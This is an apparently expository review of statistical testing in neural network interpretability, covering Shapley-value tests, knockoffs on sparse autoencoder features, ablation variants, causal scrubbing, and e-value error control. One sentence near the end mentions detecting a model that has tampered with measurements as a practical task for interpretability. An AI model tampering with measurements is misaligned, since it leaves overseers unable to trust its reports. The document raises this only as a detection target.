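Many people explain a model's prediction with Shapley values, which come from game theory. To compute the Shapley value of a patient's weight, we hold a subset of the patient's other measurements at their real values, draw the rest, including weight, at random given those values, and average the model's output. We then hold weight at its real value too, redraw the rest, and record how much the average changes. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all possible subsets.

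*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) attaches a test to each subset of features. The null hypothesis is that holding feature j at its real value doesn't change the distribution of the output. The test compares one output where j is held fixed to K outputs where it isn't, and it is valid for the same reason as the CRT. The paper then examines what γ, the rise in the average output, implies about the expected p-value.

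For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, part of the answer takes only a few lines. Let Γ be the difference between one random output with j held fixed and one without it, so that γ is the average of Γ. Because Γ is never more than 1, its average can't exceed the probability that it is positive. The probability that an output without j is at least as high as the output with j is therefore at most 1 − γ. Putting this into the p-value formula gives

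expected p ≤ 1 − γK/(K + 1).

When γ is negative, the expected p-value is also at least (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1). With many draws, the expected p-value is below 0.05 if γ is above 0.95 and above 0.05 if γ is below −0.22. Values of γ in between don't determine which side of 0.05 it falls on.

The bound for the whole Shapley value φ is weaker still. Under the null hypothesis that j makes no difference alongside any subset, the expected p-value is at most 2 × (1 − φK/(K + 1)). This bound falls to 0.05 only when φ is about 0.975 or more. Teneggi and colleagues give the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which of them a clinician should report. The bound is above 1 for all four, so it doesn't help the clinician choose.

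One experiment used microscope images of blood and a network that detects malaria-infected cells with over 99% accuracy. Each image was divided into four quadrants. When one quadrant contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its p-values were close to zero. In another image, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of these, the direct tests rejected the half of the null hypotheses in which the other infected quadrant was hidden. The bound from the Shapley value was about 1, so it missed this effect.

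This favours running the tests over inferring significance from Shapley values. But the tests are impractical for searching a network, since four quadrants require eight tests each and 512 features would require 2⁵¹¹ each. The blood-image experiment also didn't test the benefits of realistic replacements, because Teneggi and colleagues replaced each hidden quadrant with an average over the training images, regardless of what the rest of the image contained.

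### Testing concepts inside an image model

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, moved from testing pixels to testing representations inside the network. They studied models that turn both images and text into vectors and classify an image by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". The vector for a word such as "tail" is a direction in the same space. Projecting the image's vector onto it gives a score for how much "tail" the image contains, much as an SAE feature's activation measures how strongly its direction is present. The tests use the model's score for a class as the response, so they concern the model's output rather than the true label.

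They distinguish three null hypotheses:

- The class score is independent of the concept score across images.
- The class score is independent of the concept score given the other concept scores. "Stick" may be associated with "dog" only because photographs with sticks also tend to contain tails and paws.
- For one particular image, fixing the concept at its observed score doesn't change the distribution of the class score, given some of the other concepts.

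For the third, they draw many image vectors that match the fixed concept scores and run the classifier on each.

All three tests are sequential bets of the kind described above, and they use e-values to control the FDR however the concepts depend on each other. With 20 concepts and a 5% target, the bet on the first concept on the list must multiply its starting stake by 400, the second by 200 and the third by about 133. The tests also rank the concepts, because those with stronger effects usually reach their thresholds after fewer images.

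The most convincing check used artificial images of coloured digits, where the true relations were known. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count the digits of each kind. The number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which influenced the number of red threes. Blue zeros were therefore associated with red threes, but independent of them given green fives. The conditional test kept its false positive rate for blue zeros at or below the intended 5%. However, it needed enough data and a suitable measure of the difference between distributions. With only 100 images, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives, and a version limited to linear differences detected almost nothing.

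Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. The experiment covered ten animal species and eight models, with 20 attributes per species, half of which the animal has. Each method's ten highest-ranked attributes counted as important and were compared with the animal's real attributes using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The simple association test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57, and an earlier method based on a linear model 0.53. These scores measure how well the rankings match the animals, but an attribute that the animal has may play no part in the model's decision. The scores also don't check the FDR, because the top ten attributes always count as important.

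The tests for single images did better on photographs of birds, reaching an F1 score of 0.93 when they held one other concept fixed. That experiment used human annotations of each bird instead of the model's concept scores. On everyday photographs without annotations, pairs of models agreed on whether a concept was important 71% of the time, compared with 96% for the birds. Teneggi and Sulam attribute the drop partly to having to estimate the conditional distribution.

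They also list their reliance on a conditional sampler as a limitation. Their samplers look up similar examples in the data, which works for about 20 user-chosen concepts. An SAE has thousands of features, and nobody knows in advance which are relevant.

### Knockoffs for 512 SAE features

In November 2025, Enkhbayar applied the knockoff filter to SAE features, using 4,096 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), each labelled positive or negative. The SAE turned Pythia-70M's layer-3 activations on these sentences into 32,768 features. Since 4,096 sentences are too few for a stable estimate of how so many features vary together, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

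Enkhbayar followed the standard procedure for the remaining steps, drawing knockoffs from a normal distribution, fitting a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns, and computing W from the coefficients. At q = 0.1 the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. The highest-scoring feature was active on 74% of the sentences, and the third-highest on only 5%.

This improves on picking features that look interpretable, because the filter tests all 512 features together and has a stated error target. Choosing these features by activity doesn't bias the result, because the choice didn't use the labels. However, several of the study's conclusions don't follow from the method.

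The test relates features to the dataset's sentiment labels and doesn't use Pythia's output. Deleting every layer after layer 3 would leave the same 129 features, because neither the labels nor the layer-3 activations would change. The selected features therefore reflect information available at layer 3, whether or not the network later uses it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance, but also presents the method as a way to find "real computational patterns".

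The filter also conditions on only 511 other features and leaves out the remaining 32,256. If a praise feature were among those left out, an exclamation-mark feature that merely accompanies it could correctly pass the test, because it would add information about sentiment beyond the other 511 features, even if it added none beyond the full set.

Enkhbayar's filter selected 129 of the 512 features and seems to have missed some relevant ones. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If the knockoffs are valid, null features are positive about as often as negative, so at most about 180 of the 332 positives should be null. That leaves at least about 152 relevant features, more than the filter selected, and some of its selections are probably false. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious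 correlations, but failing to pass a threshold isn't evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

Low power would not be surprising, because Enkhbayar used the simplest construction that Barber and Candès describe, which gives every feature the same s.

Enkhbayar makes a more basic mistake in interpreting negative values. The paper lists the five features with the most negative W, from −0.445 to −0.297, and calls such features "actively misleading", suggesting that their knockoffs provide a more useful signal. But the knockoffs contain no information about sentiment that the real features lack. A negative W means that the knockoff scored higher than the real feature by chance. The filter counts these cases, including all five listed features, to estimate its false discoveries. Enkhbayar adds that a search based on correlations would have selected the five features, but gives no correlations.

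Two other figures are meant to show how clearly the selected features stand out. Their average W is 5.40 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, and the gap between the two groups is 1.79 standard deviations. Both figures compare W between groups that were chosen by W, so even pure noise would show a difference. If you draw 512 numbers from a standard normal distribution and call the largest 129 "selected", the same formulas give a ratio of about 2.0 and a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. The observed gap is smaller than that, so it is no evidence of a real signal. The ratio of 5.40 is well above what normal noise would produce, but Enkhbayar's usual mark of a meaningful signal is a ratio of 2 to 3, and the low end of that range is no higher than the ratio from noise.

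The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is little help because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to fit the model. With up to 1,024 columns and 4,096 sentences, a model can score well above chance partly by fitting noise in the sample.

All the results come from a single random seed, although a new draw of knockoffs can change the selection, as *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) points out. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce the list of 129 features exactly, but it doesn't show how many of them would be selected in another draw. Repeating the filter 50 times would take little compute at this scale.

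The study is also inconsistent about its assumptions. The abstract mentions a normal approximation to the feature distribution, but the introduction describes FDR control with "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". Knockoffs don't require independent features, but the ones used here do require normality. If a feature is zero on 95% of sentences, its knockoff will still almost never be exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails.

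We can't tell how much this matters, because nobody knows which of the 512 features are relevant to sentiment. But a researcher could keep the real activations, invent labels that depend on 50 features she chooses, and run the filter on those labels. Repeating this many times would show whether the average share of false discoveries stays below 10%. Without such a check, the 10% is a target rather than a measured error rate, though the 129 features are still reasonable candidates for further study.

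### Better samplers and later work

A more flexible conditional sampler might remove the need to assume normality. TabPFN is a neural network trained on many artificial tables to predict one column from the others. It gives a full distribution for each missing value and needs no further training. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses it for both halves of the CRT. One TabPFN model predicts Y from all the features, and the test statistic is the average log-probability it gives to the true values of Y on held-out rows. Another predicts 200 quantiles of feature j from the other features, and the test draws replacement values from these at random. If a feature is usually zero, most of those quantiles could be zero too, which a normal distribution can't reproduce.

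Salem tested every feature in 11 artificial datasets, with 1,000 replacements per test and five runs per dataset. The test found all the relevant features in eight of the datasets. The false positive rate was 10% in a dataset with correlated features and 7% in one with a weak signal, against a target of 5%. These rates represent two false positives in 20 tests and one in 15, which are too few to confirm Salem's interpretation that the sampler was imperfect. Across all the datasets, the reported rates amount to about eight false positives in 280 tests, or 2.9%.

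In the result most relevant to SAE features, the test didn't detect X₁ in any of five runs, even though Y depends only on X₁. In this dataset, X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise, so the two have a correlation of 0.995, and X₁ adds very little information about Y once X₂ is known. SAEs can produce similar groups of features because they sometimes split one concept across several. In another dataset with the same formula for X₂, the test detected X₁ every time, but Salem reports a correlation of about 0.7 there. The formula and the reported correlation can't both be right, so that success is hard to interpret.

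In Salem's test, Y is one column of a table and the features are the other columns, so the test gives no information about the inside of a network. In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) feed variables and their knockoffs into a neural network, but they use the network only to measure which variables matter and don't test its activations.

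Guo and colleagues come closer to what Enkhbayar attempted. They searched SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 for associations with the model's log-probability for the correct answer. Their importance measure allows for correlations between features but doesn't use knockoffs or conditional draws. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task, 756 feature-task pairs remained.

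They then steered the models by adding a multiple of each selected feature's direction to the activations. In 28 comparisons, the feature with the highest importance statistic had the largest effect on the output only three times. An estimate from the model's gradients identified the feature with the largest effect 16 times. Using the model's output instead of dataset labels, and correcting for the number of tests, still didn't reliably identify the features that would change the output most when steered.

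## The case for ablation as it is practised

A researcher can find out which features change a model's output by setting their activations to any value she likes, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. Epidemiologists studying whether coffee causes lung cancer have to adjust for smoking because they can't choose who drinks coffee. If they could assign coffee by lottery, the coffee drinkers would smoke no more than anyone else on average, and any difference in lung cancer would be due to the coffee. Ablation works like that lottery because the researcher chooses the new value without regard to the other activations. Features that tend to fire together therefore can't confound the result, and she needs no model of how they vary together.

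A researcher can compute an ablation's exact effect for a given prompt and replacement value, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). The replacement is hard to choose because there is no activation value that means the component is absent.

### Five kinds of ablation

Write M(x) for the model's output on prompt x and A(x) for the value of component A on that prompt. Let M_A(x, a) be the output when the researcher sets A to a and lets the rest of the network recompute. The ablations differ in their choice of a:

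| Ablation | Ablated output | What it removes | What it inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M_A(x, 0) | The component's average value and its variation between prompts | A value that may never occur naturally |
| Mean | M_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | The variation only | An average that may not resemble any real activation |
| Resample | M_A(x, A(X′)), with X′ an independent random prompt | The link between the activation and the current prompt | Information about another prompt |
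| Counterfactual | M_A(x, A(π(x))), with π(x) an edited copy of x | The information that the edit changes | The matching information from the edited prompt |
| Optimal | M_A(x, a*), with a* the constant that gives the lowest average loss | All information about the current prompt | As little misleading information as a constant can |

Suppose an attention head produces the same output on every prompt, and later layers rely on it. Zero ablation may severely impair the model, while mean ablation has no effect. The model needs the head's output, but that output carries no information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the component.

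For the IOI task, the edited prompt π(x) keeps the wording and changes the names. Another common task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year. The edit changes 1889 to 1801, so that almost any ending is valid. Such edits are harder to make for other tasks. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the activations no longer line up with those from the original prompt.

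### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work without it. Later layers may still depend on those activations staying within their usual range. Resampling preserves that range, whereas zero and mean ablation remove the variation.

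Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole explanation. The researcher first writes her hypothesis as a small graph of features and matches each feature to a part of the network. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, and start at the output.
2. Look at each part of the network that feeds into the current one. If the hypothesis assigns it a feature, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the reference input on that feature.
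3. Treat the new input as the reference for that part, and repeat the procedure on everything that feeds into it.
4. For the parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, draw one input from the whole dataset, with no restriction, and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the current part from all these replaced values. At the output, record the loss.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

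Suppose the inputs are lists of numbers, and the hypothesis is that unit A detects whether the first number is above 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm may use A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3, but not its activation from (1, 6, 7). This rule makes the procedure resemble a conditional test.

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements shouldn't affect the loss. The score is

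loss recovered = 100% × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss)/(shuffled loss − model's loss),

where the shuffled loss is what the model gets after a random shuffle of the correct labels. If the model's loss is 0.1, the shuffled loss 1.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 70%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis about which three attention heads matter recovered 88% when it included details of how two of them work, and 72% when it included details of all three. Redwood also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer language model. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the researchers allowed for several extra paths through the network.

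A low score is a useful warning that an explanation is incomplete, but a wrong explanation can still score high because errors can cancel out. For example, suppose a model adds up a list whose last entry is always +1 or −1, but its answers are always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last entry, causal scrubbing resamples that entry freely. The error becomes 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs on each input would expose the mistake.

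Redwood Research describes other ways for a wrong or incomplete hypothesis to pass:

- Some components hold back a useful shortcut on inputs where it would fail. On a dataset where the shortcut always works, leaving these components out of the hypothesis can raise the score.
- If two features nearly always occur together, the algorithm can't tell a detector of one from a detector of the other.
- Some features are so rare that only one input in the dataset has them. There is then nothing to swap it with.

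It is also unclear how high a score should be. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to resampling because the replacement brings information of its own. They distinguish two ways an ablation can harm the output. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. In their view, a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

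Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. If A's information disappears, the sensible output is 50% for each label. The loss, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts A's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

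Li and Janson measure importance by the ablation loss gap Δ, the average KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the current prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, while counterfactual ablation is partial because the edited prompt depends on the original.

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of all total ablations. Let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the replacement is the constant a. If a total ablation draws its replacement at random, the draw doesn't depend on the prompt, so the gap is the average of g over those draws. That average can't be lower than the minimum of g, which optimal ablation achieves. For example, if resampling picks one of two values with equal probability, and g is 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other, the resample gap is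 0.4 and the optimal gap is at most 0.2. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, because the optimal constant achieves a lower loss without carrying any information about the prompt.

There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They then compared the methods on the IOI task, using all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and its 12 MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately:

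| Ablation | Average gap Δ | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

By this account, for the median component, spoofing makes up about 89% of the gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison because the edited prompt keeps most of the original words, which limits contradictions. Optimal ablation produces the ranking of components closest to that standard. But this shows only that two ablation methods agree, since the true importance of each component is unknown.

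The same pattern appears in circuits. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections on the IOI task and ablated the rest, the best circuit's gap under optimal ablation was 32% smaller than under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resampling. The ablation method also affects how the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand compares with automatically found ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a gap only 29% smaller than the manual circuit's, whereas under the other ablations, automatically found circuits with fewer connections have gaps 84–85% smaller.

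They also looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They ablated the words for the subject, then restored a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. With optimal ablation, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 brought back 42.6%, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%. With random noise, the established method, the peak was 20.2% and the middle layers averaged 7.0%. Optimal ablation gives a sharper contrast between layers, but this may have limited practical use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which the layers that seemed to store a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit.

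A small gap can also be misleading. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constants may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup heads on the IOI task show that models do have some.

Janson also co-wrote *Panning for Gold*, the paper that introduced model-X knockoffs, but he and Li don't recommend conditional resampling here. They argue that it often makes little sense to demand realistic combinations of internal components, because these components nearly determine one another. They care more about how later layers process the new value. An unusual value does no harm if later layers process it like the original, but an ordinary value can spoof them if it belongs to another prompt. This is a serious reply to the argument that ablations are misleading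 because they create rare combinations. However, Li and Janson don't offer an error rate. They describe checking whether the optimal gap is close to zero as "in a sense, a testing procedure", but give no p-value or cut-off for it.

### What benchmarks use, and what researchers choose by hand

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses counterfactual ablation as its standard because every component then takes a value it would really have on some input. The benchmark scores a circuit by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains.

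*MIB* uses mean and optimal ablation only to find circuits. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where 0 is a perfect score, a fast gradient method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do best, because the benchmark also uses it for scoring. They also simplified optimal ablation to save compute, so we can't tell from these scores which method measures importance best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some of the strongest gradient methods did much worse when the evaluation switched to zero ablation.

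Researchers usually set the threshold for inclusion in a circuit by hand. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose ablation raises the loss by less than a chosen amount. *MIB* avoids relying on one threshold by scoring circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network. This makes methods easier to compare, but a researcher publishing a particular circuit still has to choose its size.

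How much the choice of replacement matters can depend on the question. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the results of removing components differed by at most seven percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation. But keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved 33% of predictions under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Reporting only the zero-ablation figure would make the circuit look much more complete.

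The result of an ablation can depend even on how it is coded. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of setting a head to zero in a model with 144 heads. One natural implementation acts after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it doesn't isolate any of them. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The correct version's ranking of the heads was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between two separate sets of data, and on new data its top five heads had larger effects than any of 1,000 sets of matched controls.

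Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report circuits with any measure of uncertainty. To test how stable circuits are, they drew 100 resampled datasets for each task and repeated the whole circuit search on each one. They also varied the prompts, the replacement values and the search settings, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. A component's effect varied widely between prompts, faster approximations added more noise, and nearly every source of variation produced substantially different circuits.

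Averaging over many prompts can give a precise estimate of an effect that varies between them. If a component's effect averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, which is precise enough to show that the effect isn't zero. But with an inclusion threshold of 0.2, the same component would enter the circuit in only about half of all repetitions of the experiment.

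### The dead salmons critique

Méloux and other colleagues make a broader criticism in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They consider the chance correlations they found in a random network the easy case, because a correction for multiple testing would remove them. In harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than the effect the same method finds in a network that has learned nothing.

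They tested this with probes, which are simple models trained to predict a label from activations. They compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 copies with random weights. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings, which are the model's input, already explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

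These experiments don't test ablation, because probes read activations without changing them. The paper's main argument against ablation is that components can be redundant. In its simplest example, components A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting either component to zero has no effect because the other still works, so ablating one at a time makes both look unimportant. Keeping either one alone reproduces the output perfectly. A alone, B alone, and the two together are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits, and a preference for the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B.

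No p-value can break that tie, as the paper acknowledges, but more interventions can. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which a circuit containing only B can't explain. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only A. This part of the critique therefore supports using a wider range of interventions but gives no reason to replace them with tests of association.

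### Effect size and significance

Defenders of current practice can also reply that significance is the wrong thing to look for. Nearly every component has some effect on the output, so with enough prompts, almost every test will reject the hypothesis of no effect. Suppose ablating a head changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 prompts, this average is 0.4 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 prompts, it is 6.3 standard errors from zero and clearly significant, but it is only 0.3% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task. Requiring a minimum effect size would exclude this head despite its significance.

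This is a good reason to report effect sizes, but they also need a suitable comparison. The sentiment probes had large effects relative to guessing, but the comparison with random networks showed that little of this came from training.

Another reply is to judge methods by whether they are useful. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models probably couldn't be achieved. He recommended evaluating methods on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a goal but points out that a benchmark result without a baseline or a measure of uncertainty can also be due to chance. The extra work can be small, since 20 randomised comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some kinds of comparison need no retraining.

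The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands. A researcher who ablates 144 heads to choose five for further study will examine those five more closely anyway. But with tens of thousands of SAE features, she may have too many candidates to check by hand.

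## The case for error control on measured ablation effects

A researcher with too many candidates to check by hand can still use ablations and choose which effects to report with a multiple-testing procedure. Each ablation gives one measured effect per prompt. If she draws the prompts at random from the class her claim is about, these effects are a random sample, and she can test whether their mean differs from zero. Like ablation itself, this doesn't require a conditional sampler.

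### A paired test of one feature

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on eight IOI prompts, with and without one SAE feature, and records how far the logit difference drops on each. The drops are 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. Baseline logit differences vary a good deal between prompts, which could easily hide a drop of that size, but comparing each prompt with itself removes this variation.

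A simple test flips the signs of the drops. If the ablation is as likely to raise the logit difference by a given amount as to lower it, all 256 patterns of plus and minus signs are equally likely. Only three give an average drop of 0.3 or more: the observed pattern, the one with every sign positive, and the one in which the other 0.1 is negative instead. The p-value is therefore 3/256, or 0.012.

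She could compute such a p-value for every feature and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. But she ablates all the features on the same prompts, so an unusual batch can push many effects in the same direction and make the p-values dependent. She also has to fix the number of prompts in advance. E-values deal with both problems.

### From ablation effects to an e-process

The running total in the sequential conditional randomization test is an e-process, meaning that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. To build an e-process from ablation effects, she first clips the drops to lie between −1 and 1 so that the total can't become negative. She then starts with 1 and multiplies by 1 + 0.5 × drop after each prompt. If the average drop is zero or less, each factor averages at most 1.

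The eight drops give factors of 1.20, 1.05, 1.30, 0.95, 1.15, 1.25, 1.10 and 1.20, which multiply to 2.95. She would need a product of 20 to reject at the 5% level, although she could already reject with the sign-flip test on the same data. This test requires more evidence because it allows her to stop at any time. If the product kept growing at the same rate, it would pass 20 after about 23 prompts.

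The 0.5 is arbitrary. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adjusts the size of each bet using the results so far. The guarantee still holds as long as the bet on each prompt doesn't depend on that prompt.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. Their e-BH procedure sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the null hypotheses for the top k. Here α is the target FDR. With ten features and α = 0.1, the k-th e-value must be at least 100/k:

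| Rank k | E-value | Required (100/k) | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | no |
| 3 | 36 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | yes |
| 6 | 9 | 16.7 | no |

The other four e-values are below 4 and fall short too. The largest k that works is 5, so the researcher reports five features, including those at ranks 2 and 4.

Derandomized knockoffs apply the same rule to their averaged scores, and the same proof works. The proportion of false discoveries is at most α/K times the sum of the null features' e-values, each of which has expectation at most 1. Expectations add however strongly the e-values depend on each other, so the FDR is at most α with no assumption about how the features are related.

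To get the same assurance from p-values, a researcher would have to run Benjamini-Hochberg at a stricter target, about a fifth of the original one for 89 features. E-BH also tolerates small errors in its assumptions. If the null e-values average 1.1 instead of 1, a 5% target still keeps the false discovery rate to at most 5.5%. But Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more power when the assumptions behind them hold.

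According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-BH still controls the FDR when the researcher chooses which hypothesis to collect data on as she goes and stops whenever she likes. She can therefore stop testing features early if they show no effect and use the remaining forward passes on the others.

### Khera's test on the IOI task

Khera presented this combination at an ICML workshop in July 2026. The null hypothesis is that a feature isn't causally necessary for the behaviour. The method builds an e-process for each candidate from paired ablations and uses e-BH to select the discoveries.

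On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05. This is reassuring, but ten runs are too few to confirm the 5% level, since a procedure that made a false discovery in one run out of five would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten runs without one. The proof is stronger evidence here than the simulation. Khera also found that the procedure recovered a larger share of relevant features when their effects were larger, so it tends to miss weak ones.

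On GPT-2 small, it selected six of 89 candidate features for the IOI task. Under the e-BH rule, the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, and the seventh must have been below 254. An e-value of 200 would have been convincing if Khera had tested that feature alone, so the 83 features it didn't select aren't necessarily irrelevant.

Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. How much evidence this adds depends on how many of the other 83 also do, because any candidate for an IOI study may well look relevant. Wang and Ramdas show that a researcher may drop features for any reason after seeing the results, if the rest meet the threshold for the shorter list. Without the sixth feature, the other five would each need an e-value of at least 356.

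Khera also ran model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit on the same data, and they selected nothing. The Gaussian fit was probably bad for sparse SAE features, but the empty list may have another cause. If the run used knockoff+ at the same 5% level, it had to select either no features or at least 20, so even perfect knockoffs could not have produced a list of six. The plain knockoff filter has no such minimum. It returns nothing only if the W with the largest absolute value is negative or every W is zero, so an empty list from that version would be more informative.

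The two methods also tested different hypotheses. The knockoffs tested for conditional association and Khera's test for the effect of an intervention, so the count of six against zero doesn't measure their relative power. A fairer comparison would run both on simulated data where we know whether each null hypothesis is true, with enough relevant features for knockoff+ to be able to report them.

### Single-token features in seven configurations

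*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* applies error control to ablations on a much larger scale. A single-token feature responds to one word and its variants, such as "follow", "follows" and "followed", so removing the feature should lower the model's logit for that word.

For the ablations, the study picks features whose direction closely matches the word's embedding. It subtracts each feature's contribution wherever the feature is active in 4,096 passages of web text, and averages the change in the word's logit. It then does the same with five randomly chosen features from the same SAE, at the same positions and for the same word. These controls have similar average activations, to help rule out the possibility that removing anything of that size would change the logit as much.

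Each layer gets one p-value, from a Mann-Whitney test. This test ranks all the changes in the layer together and checks whether those from single-token features cluster at the negative end. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across 208 layers, 178 were significant:

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Features whose word keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
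| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The last column is the share of features whose word stays within about twice its original rank in predictions read directly from the ablated layer. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest median drop in the logit, but the word almost always stays within that range. The results also depend on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, twice as many layers are significant with BatchTopK features as with GemmaScope features.

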